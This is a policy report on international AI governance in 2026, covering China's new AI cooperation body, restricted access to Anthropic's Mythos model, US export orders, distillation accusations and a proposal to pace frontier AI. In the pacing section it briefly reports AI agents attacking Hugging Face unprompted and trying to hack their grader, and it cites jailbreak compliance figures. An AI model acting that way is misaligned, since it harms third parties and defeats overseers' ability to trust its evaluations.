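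In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Fortune (2026) connects the remark to the American-led restrictions that have kept advanced technology from China. Xi endorsed human control and made the containment charge within two sentences, with no sign that he saw a conflict. Taken literally, the two positions are compatible, because someone can object to chip controls and still accept a rule that restricts the United States and China equally. Xi did not say whether China would accept such a rule.

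He was more specific about benefits. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes. It will set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. The training places come to fewer than 40 per country if shared equally among the Group of 77's more than 130 members. The offer does not include computing power, which is the scarcest AI resource in most of these countries and the one a compute cap would ration.

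Xi said that help for the Global South would prevent "new historical injustice in AI." Veronika Blablová, of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava, reads this as a definition of safety. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she argues that the new organization treats safety and governance as a matter of giving capabilities to states that lack them. To someone who thinks of safety this way, a limit on capabilities would seem to take away what was supposed to make people safer. This is the best evidence in the Shanghai texts that the AI-divide framing could obstruct limits, but it rests on a reading of speeches, and the fourth purpose in Article 2 is about shared risks in the ordinary sense.

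Blablová otherwise expects little of the organization. She describes it as a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries, and thinks it may serve Beijing mainly as a permanent group of supporters for its positions at the UN. That could matter when developing countries have to agree on a joint text, because members that want Chinese training and models would have another reason not to contradict China.

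China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute that combines the AI-divide framing with support for limits. The institute contrasts a Chinese path of equality and open-source sharing with an American path of export controls and exclusive clubs. It also lists six areas where the two sides could still cooperate, one of which is joint governance of extreme high-risk AI, including models that could help someone make biological weapons. The institute may not speak for Beijing, but it does not treat talk of catastrophic risk as only a pretext.

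### Who joined, and who stayed out

Officials from 102 countries and international organizations attended the Shanghai conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Pakistan's Ishaq Dar among the signatories, along with representatives of Kazakhstan, Laos, Russia and Indonesia. Eight more states signed later, including Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but a rough count puts their share of the population at about 40 percent, with more than two-fifths of those people living in China.

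Cai and Guan's report, published the same month, explains why a list like this was never going to include the whole Global South. They sort developing countries into four types along two dimensions. One is capability, which they measure by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions. The other is what a government wants from AI governance, which they infer from strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships. They give capability more weight because it determines which choices a government has.

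A "development-first" government directs AI towards growth and public services. A "rule-balancing" one adopts outside safety and compliance rules and adapts them to local conditions. A "sovereignty-shaping" government wants its own technology and rules. An "external-embedding" one relies on regional and international bodies for its policies. The table compares these types with SESEC's list of 37 members.

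| Type | Examples in Cai and Guan | On SESEC's list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union states | 13 of the Union's 55 members, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Tanzania | Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, DR Congo and others |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN | 7 of 11 members, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Viet Nam | Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines, Timor-Leste |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Brazil | India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
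| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Cuba, Dominica | All the Pacific island states, most of the Caribbean |

The sovereignty-shaping countries might eventually train their own frontier models, so a compute cap would constrain them most. Three of the four did not join the World AI Cooperation Organization. India had complained about the American chip quotas and wants its own models, but it stayed out despite the organization's promise of a non-discriminatory environment, most likely because of its rivalry with China. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have built their AI plans around American chips and had more to lose by antagonizing the United States. These governments might use the language of the AI divide in a negotiation over limits, but they would not take their position from China.

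Surprisingly, neither Bangladesh nor DR Congo was on the list of signatories, though both made some of the most detailed requests for help at the UN in September 2026. Thailand did not sign either, although its prime minister attended the opening in Shanghai, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, finds the Chinese offer more attractive than most of Beijing's earlier attempts at such organizations, but says she won't be convinced it has traction until a broader range of countries joins.

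None of the organization's 37 members is among the eighteen countries that the Biden administration favoured in its chip rule, and about a quarter were under an American arms embargo when the rule came out, including Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela. The charge that American restrictions are discriminatory describes these governments' own position. For Kenya or Indonesia, cheap models and training are probably reason enough to sign.

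Cai and Guan conclude that developing countries are unlikely to become a "third pole" in AI governance soon. They expect loose cooperation on particular issues, naming affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services, but not limits on dangerous capabilities. Their recommendations include a multilateral fund for capacity-building and slower, phased obligations for countries with little capacity, both of which would fit easily into a bargain over limits. They are more sceptical than Chinese officials, adding that it is easy to get developing countries to sign agreements and much harder to give them the means to evaluate models or regulate what they buy. The same objection applies to a treaty on limits, because a government that cannot evaluate a model cannot tell whether another party is cheating and would have to rely on whoever can.

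### Developing countries that have asked for limits

Developing countries' support for binding limits on AI has been strongest on weapons. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a treaty on autonomous weapons at a conference in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023, and West African governments did the same in Freetown in April 2024. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on the subject, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. These governments did not ask for benefits in return. They had little to give up, because other countries' armies would have such weapons first, and a ban would protect them. This suggests that many developing countries have no general aversion to forbidding a dangerous use of AI, but it is a poor guide to how they would react to a cap on computing power that they hope to use for their own economies. The Shanghai organization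 cannot take up the subject because it is confined to civilian AI, and two of the three states that voted against the talks are founding members.

Support is thinner on frontier AI, and it does not divide members from non-members. Among the governments that spoke at the UN in September, Pakistan, which was open to pacing, had signed in Shanghai. Barbados, which wanted jointly written rules, and Nigeria, which played down the dangers, had not.

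## Restricted access to the most capable models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. A private company had set this limit while UN members were still adopting texts without limits on dangerous AI. The countries left without access had no more say in the decision than in the 2025 chip quotas.

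### What the model could do, and who got it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's developers, in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a common video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

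Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The aim was for these groups to find and fix flaws before other developers had models as strong. Anthropic did not plan a general release, and said that offering such models widely would first require safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

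In the same announcement, Anthropic called these capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Readers in Delhi or Beijing had already seen safety and national advantage combined in the chip quotas. This time, outsiders could check part of the safety argument, because the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had received the reports and patched the flaws. A government could therefore believe the danger was real without trusting Anthropic's motives.

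### Why exclusion leaves a country exposed

Attackers and software owners can use the same skill to find flaws in software. When Anthropic's security researchers published their results, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the researchers kept the details secret. For a time, the partners could search their own code with a tool that nobody else had.

Countries outside the programme still benefited from it, because when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, a user in Nairobi can install the same update as a user in New York. But the partners had no reason to examine software that a Kenyan bank or ministry had written for itself, and a patch doesn't protect a machine that nobody updates. The owners of such systems need access to a strong model, or help from someone who has it, preferably before attackers get one.

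In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to its own within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced security tools. Its programme then included about 200 organisations, counting those added that day.

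The risk extends beyond the excluded country. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), head of the International Monetary Fund, warned that a major attack on payments or access to deposits could grow into a wider loss of confidence. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to want Indian banks protected.

### Requests from outside, and the widening of June

Finance officials were among the first to ask for access. On 16 April, PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* cited a Bloomberg report that officials and bankers outside the United States feared they would learn less than their American counterparts. Retail Banker International reported that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have Mythos, to keep competition fair and reduce misuse.

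India made the most detailed requests of any developing country. Its finance minister warned bank heads about the threat to financial data, and the government opened talks with both Washington and Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* describes the aim as "equitable" access, so that India's critical infrastructure would not be compromised. In May, Business Today (2026) reported that the government had also asked Anthropic to host its models in India because it feared depending on systems under foreign jurisdiction. India was asking to join the restricted group, a much milder demand than asking Anthropic to abandon the restriction.

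The White House was part of the obstacle to wider access. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration opposed, on security grounds, a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, and adds that Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission to ask Washington for permission. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access* summarises a Nikkei report that mentions another worry, that more users might leave the US government too little computing power to run Mythos itself. That concern is unrelated to the model's danger, and excluded governments could fairly call it putting America first.

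On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also required each organisation to meet security standards.

The threshold of 100 million people appears neutral and is a sensible way to prevent the most harm, but only about sixteen countries have that many inhabitants. An attack that shut down Ghana's entire power grid would fall below the threshold, while an attack on a software supplier with customers in many countries would easily exceed it. Anthropic did not apply the figure to every partner, but a rule like this favours countries that are home to such suppliers.

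Business Today (2026) reproduces a Financial Times list of fourteen of the countries. Twelve were among the eighteen allies that the Biden administration had exempted from its chip quotas, and the other two were Switzerland and India. India was the only developing country on the list. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) reports that fewer than ten Indian organisations had access in early June, and that the country's large IT services companies were not among them.

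India complained about unequal access and then gained some, but it is unclear whether the complaint was the cause. Anthropic already wanted to admit more organisations, and Germany, South Korea and others received access at the same time.

### The American order of 12 June

Ten days after the widening, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its two newest models. These were Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, and Fable 5, a model of similar ability that Anthropic had released to the general public with safeguards that block or weaken its answers in risky areas. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

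According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The directive's legal basis was also weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a license requirement for every foreign person in the world unprecedented, and notes that the Commerce Department had long advised that using software remotely was not an export.

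On 26 June the department exempted selected American "trusted partners" from the Mythos restriction. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In the meantime, some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, had kept the preview version, but the EU's cybersecurity agency had lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

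The angriest reactions came from American allies. Fortune (2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could end overnight. Both politicians come from countries that Washington had favoured in its chip rule. Their complaint about dependence closely resembles the one that Chinese writers make on behalf of developing countries, so a restriction can provoke it even without the AI-divide framing.

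### A country that could not use Claude at all

Few people in DR Congo were waiting for Mythos, because until September 2026 they could not officially use any version of Claude, Anthropic's line of models. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how people got around the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and so risked losing their accounts for breaking the terms of use. Businesses could hardly build a product on a service they were not allowed to use. After official outreach to Anthropic, the country's digital ministry announced that Claude was available. Neither the ministry nor the company explained what had changed.

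Mbaya objects that Anthropic gave no reasons, not that it discriminated, and says there is no evidence of motive. Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries but does not explain why a country is missing or what it would have to do to be added. Sanctions, payment systems or data-protection law might explain the omission, and if the company had said which, Congolese officials would have known what to fix. Mbaya contrasts this lack of explanation with the prompt public explanation customers received in June. This complaint is stronger than the one against the 100-million threshold, because Anthropic could have answered it easily and without reducing safety.

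### The distillation dispute

An access limit can also fail because permitted users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes "transfer stations", resellers that get around the American companies' regional restrictions by disguising where requests come from. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, saying, according to Just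 Security, that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable was meant to give the public a very capable model without its dangerous skills. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and the agencies list software engineering among the skills they say Moonshot copied. A safeguarded model may therefore pass on some of the ability that its safeguards are meant to contain, though nobody has published a measure of how much.

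China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a normal and neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. The spokesperson said the United States wanted to keep its "monopoly in computing power and data" and stop other countries from sharing in the gains from AI. This combines the containment charge with the discrimination charge, since the accused companies were all Chinese but the ministry presented other countries as victims too. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) attributes that response to the foreign ministry.

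The Commerce Ministry was right about part of the motive. The American agencies called distillation a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", and in May Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had urged Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. That motive does not make the accusation of fake accounts and disguised requests false. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, objects that the agencies published no evidence, but the ministry defended the technique and did not mention the alleged disguises. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity, not that it directed it.

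The agencies recommended that American companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web's article objects that innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing it. Some innocent customers would probably be wrongly suspected more often than others. For example, a Congolese programmer who reached Claude through a VPN before September was hiding a location, just as a transfer station does.

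A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, but said in the same statement that China was willing to hold professional discussions on AI risks on equal terms.

### Closed models and downloadable ones

Chinese accounts of the AI divide blame closed models as well as the shortage of computing power. A Zhejiang Lab report, summarised by the World Internet Conference, lists closed models as one of three causes of the divide, along with computing power and the concentration of talent. It argues that when a few companies control access through licences and online interfaces, other countries learn less about the technology and become dependent on its owners. The report recommends open-source ecosystems as part of the remedy. The June shutdown supports this argument, since an owner can switch off a hosted model but cannot take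 back weights that a user has downloaded.

That is also why downloadable models weaken any access limit. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they ask. Once one developer publishes a model with a dangerous skill, limits on everyone else's models protect very little. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies also did less safety testing. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model from that year complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

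The limit on Mythos was therefore bound to be temporary. Anthropic estimated that American models led the best Chinese models by at least several months, which is time to patch software but not enough to stop the capability from eventually spreading. Open weights also help those excluded from access. A Ghanaian bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines and search its software for flaws without permission from Anthropic or the US government.

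Chinese companies have a commercial interest in this argument. Chen and Li report that by early September, Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models closed. If that continues, developing countries will depend on closed models from two countries instead of one, and Beijing will find it harder to present open models as its answer to the divide.

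### Company decisions or agreed rules

The best argument for letting companies decide who gets access is that they can act quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos within weeks of seeing what it could do, whereas the UN took almost a year after creating its Global Dialogue to hold the first meeting. A company also knows its model better than any government does, and can loosen a restriction as its safeguards improve, as Anthropic did. In October 2026 it opened a three-tier verification programme to which any qualifying security team can apply. By November vetted security teams and life scientists could use *Claude Mythos 5.2* at about a third of the preview's price. Relying on filters alone in April would have been riskier than restricting access. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate that month that companies' measures against misuse had had mixed success.

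A company's voluntary limits bind only that company, so Anthropic's restraint placed no duty on Moonshot or OpenAI. The June order also showed that Anthropic's home government could override its choices in an afternoon. The company also decides whether outsiders can test its models. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. The institute had been the only foreign body with early access to Mythos Preview, and it was the closest thing to an independent assessor for governments that cannot test models themselves.

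Anthropic's leaders agree that companies should not decide alone. Jack Clark, its head of policy, told an IMF panel in October that it "cannot only be companies making these decisions" (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers examine every model above a certain level of compute for dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that government be able to block a release. It also called for democracies to coordinate such rules in a coalition that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and admit less closely aligned countries that meet its standards.

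This would give India or Kenya a stated way to qualify, which neither the chip quotas nor the Mythos programme did. China would gain little, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression and Amodei wants the existing chip controls on China tightened. Yet a rule against publishing the weights of models that can break into computer systems would need China's consent more than any other country's, because Chinese companies are the main suppliers of strong downloadable models.

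## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI, and China's answer

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies and countries willing to meet their standards. In an essay on 12 September he asked for a worldwide slowdown of frontier AI, which he said would need China's cooperation, and also asked Washington to keep denying China advanced chips. Beijing's answers are the most direct evidence so far of how China responds to a proposed limit on dangerous AI. That evidence is weaker because the proposal came from a company's chief executive and no government had adopted it.

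### Why Amodei wanted a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

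Under Amodei's plan, companies would take enough time over each advance to align their models (make them reliably do what people intend), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study how these faults arise. He believes even "an extra year or two" spent on this work could greatly reduce the risk.

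Amodei's plan begins with "embedded evaluators". Each company would give an outside team, such as the American testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments and would examine both its training methods and its finished models. He compares this to the banking regulators who work inside some banks, and he committed Anthropic to it immediately, whatever its competitors did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. He says the steps need not come strictly in this order.

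Others in the AI industry supported Amodei's idea. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, writes that 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter on being able to pace the frontier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to the letter, those companies think they may soon be able to automate AI research. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied to Amodei's essay the day it appeared. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes him as saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Fierce American rivals therefore agreed on the principle, which is some evidence that the worry was more than a pretext for competing with China.

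### How the American lead limits the slowdown

According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by the lead that American companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Beyond that point, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and he fears that even without an accident, they could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

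This is why Amodei's essay about slowing AI also covers chips. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and to act against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. A Chinese summary of his measures also lists action against distilling American models and stealing their weights. He wrote that these steps, if the United States carried them out well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in full in People's Daily, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*).

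Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is six months. If American companies slowed without China, they could delay for at most six months before Chinese projects caught up. If chip controls widened the lead to eighteen months, they could delay for eighteen. If China slowed as well, both sides could delay for two years and the lead would still be six months, so the companies would not need the controls to make room for the delay. Amodei wanted both the controls and the agreement. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow, and a wider lead would let American companies delay for longer in that case.

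Anthropic estimated the American lead at at least several months, which may be less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. The controls would widen the lead over three to five years, but he expected a dangerous swarm within six to twelve months, so most of the extra time for slowing down would come after the danger had arrived. In the near term, his plan depends on the lead that American companies already have, or on China's agreement.

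The proposal offered China little reason to agree. As Amodei outlined it, China would get no chips, money or technology in return for joining global coordination. If Beijing slowed and the controls stayed, it would remain behind and might fall further back. If it refused while American companies slowed on their own, it could narrow the gap. China would benefit from a lower risk of losing control of AI, since a swarm that took over the internet would affect Chinese computers too. But an American slowdown would give it part of that benefit even if it did nothing.

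Anthropic had also wanted tighter export controls before Amodei called for a slowdown. In May it credited American controls with helping to defend the democracies' lead in computing power. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic urged Washington to tighten them because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted the controls first and made the safety argument for them later. Amodei can answer that he has always regarded a Chinese lead as a danger in itself, so for him the competitive and safety arguments are the same, but that would not reassure Beijing.

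### What Beijing said in reply

The Foreign Ministry replied on 14 September, ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Guo also asked all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI. He did not say whether China would slow down, and his words could have been meant either to leave the subject open for the summit or to close it politely.

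China's Commerce Ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, who notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The mistake, if it was one, is understandable, because Amodei's requests on chips were close to what many in Congress already wanted. His request for a worldwide slowdown had no such support in Washington.

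The Global Times, a state-run tabloid, made the fullest case against the essay in an editorial on 13 September. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" presented as a rational statement about safety, and claimed that its true purpose was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", to protect an American monopoly and to shut China out of global AI governance. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) carries these passages in English. The editorial's Chinese text describes Amodei's plan as one in which the United States first chokes off China's supplies to open a gap and only then, on conditions, seeks talks about slowing down together.

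Amodei had said that his steps need not come in order, so the sequence is the newspaper's interpretation. That interpretation is fair for the chip measures, because Washington could take them immediately and alone, while coordination with China required both governments to be ready.

The editorial acknowledged that rapid progress in AI had brought a risk of losing control, and called this a problem for all of humanity. But it argued that a slowdown that excluded China would be meaningless, because China was among the largest and most open suppliers of AI, and that splitting the world's AI industry would make a loss of control more likely. A negotiator could read this as a demand to include China, though the editorial did not say what pace China would accept if it were included.

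The academics the newspaper consulted were more suspicious of the warnings themselves. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a company that governments regard as strategic infrastructure gains influence and a higher valuation. People's Daily, which republished the report, adds that he still wanted people to take long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also pointed to a commercial motive, since cheap Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's closed ones.

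### Containment, discrimination or catching up

The Chinese replies mainly objected to the proposal as containment. Amodei had publicly written that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, whereas most arguments about whether a safety measure is secretly meant to hold a country back depend on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

Writers with no stake in China's arguments also objected to the combination, and none of them relied on the idea of an AI divide to explain why China would find the proposal hard to accept. In June, three months before the Global Times made the same comparison, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found "Cold War logic" in an earlier Amodei essay. Lizzi Lee, of the US-based Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the computing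 power that frontier models need. Bauschard, an American who writes about AI and education, agreed that the United States could not stop while China continued. But he thought Amodei had not shown how a lead in AI models would turn into military domination, and he warned that Beijing might respond to a large American lead by acting while it still could.

The Chinese response barely raised the charge that the proposal discriminated against developing countries. The Global Times editorial discusses China and American hegemony but not poorer countries. Xin Qiang, a scholar of American affairs at Fudan University, came closest when he warned in Chen's article against letting AI rules "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold other countries back. The article also mentions that China's ambassador in Geneva had spoken in July of bridging AI divides, but only as background on China's record.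 A few days earlier, when the American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, China's Commerce Ministry had complained on behalf of other countries too. Beijing seems to use this argument when it suits the case, and it mostly argued for itself against a proposal that named China.

The wish to catch up is harder to detect because officials rarely give it as a reason, though commentators came close to doing so. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He also predicted that no company would really slow. His objection would apply to any slowdown the leading country proposed, even one without chip controls.

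To support this, Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, and notes that models from the two countries had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. A country this close to the front has a strong reason not to stop the race. The small gap is also a problem for Amodei, because under his own rule a small lead leaves American companies little room to slow. However, a difference in benchmark scores does not convert neatly into months of lead, and Anthropic believed that the American lead was real.

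Chinese officials and newspapers talked about containment, but China's wish to catch up would probably have led it to refuse anyway. An offer of a slowdown without the chip controls could show which reason mattered more, but nobody has made Beijing that offer. If China refused it too, the complaint about containment would look like a pretext. If the evidence favours either explanation, it favours catching up, since the commentators who rejected a slower pace mostly rejected the motives of anyone who asked for one.

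Qi's article also treats the American companies that wanted to slow down and the American officials who refused as two forms of the same effort to contain China. If both slowing down and refusing to slow down count as containment, no American position could persuade people who argue this way that a safety proposal was sincere. This is the clearest sign in the episode that the framing can obstruct a limit by itself, though it comes from commentators in a state-run newspaper, and diplomats may reason more carefully.

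Both sides used hostile language. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had described the country as "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, but concedes that the study concerned the public and not the leaders who decide. If the effect is real, it would also apply to Chinese readers of the Global Times.

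### Developing countries and the pace of AI

Of the governments that spoke at the UN that month, Pakistan's responded most directly to the idea of pacing, and a proposal could meet its condition about gatekeeping. Pakistan often sides with Beijing, but it did not repeat the Global Times's argument. India and Nigeria spoke in more general terms.

Developing countries have less to lose from a slower frontier than China does. A limit on pace, like a limit on the size of training runs, would for now restrict only the leading countries' companies. It might narrow the AI divide, since the frontier would advance more slowly while other countries adopted what already exists. But it would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would mean more deaths in every country, probably with the most where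 other treatment is scarcest.

The chip measures would affect some of these countries more than the slowdown would. Amodei wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in data centres outside China. Malaysia's data centres would have to turn away Chinese customers or police what they did. The Malaysian government could object, as it could to the chip quotas of 2025, that a dispute between two other countries was harming it. The charge of discrimination therefore has some force against the chip measures but little against the slowdown.

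### Washington's refusal

The American government rejected the slowdown before China had officially replied. On Sunday 13 September President Trump dismissed the calls for it, saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns and that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that day that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Two days later he said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted companies held accountable for what they build, but he too put staying ahead of China first.

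Amodei's proposal depended on this government to coordinate with other democracies and to hold any talks with China. He could commit Anthropic to admitting evaluators, but he could not offer Beijing a limit that bound OpenAI or Google. When Chinese commentators predicted that American companies would not really slow down, they could point to the president as evidence.

American officials said they would not slow AI development because China might overtake the United States. Chinese commentators rejected slowing on the grounds that Washington wanted to stay ahead, so each refusal reinforced the other. A verified agreement that bound both sides equally would address the American concern, but it would address the Chinese one only if it did not lock in the American lead.

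### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

The two governments still planned to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, ahead of Xi's state visit to Washington on 24 September, according to the Reuters article carried by The Straits Times. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, noted that Altman was reportedly going to the state dinner and Amodei was not. Amodei had just told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Altman had also endorsed the slowdown, so Beijing could hear the case for it from someone it found less offensive.

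The visit led to a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, a message from Washington could help officials in Beijing decide quickly whether it was an accident or an act of war. Each country protects itself by taking part, and neither has to slow its research, open its laboratories or accept a lower rank. But the hotline deals only with incidents that have already happened, and it depends on a government's willingness to admit to them.

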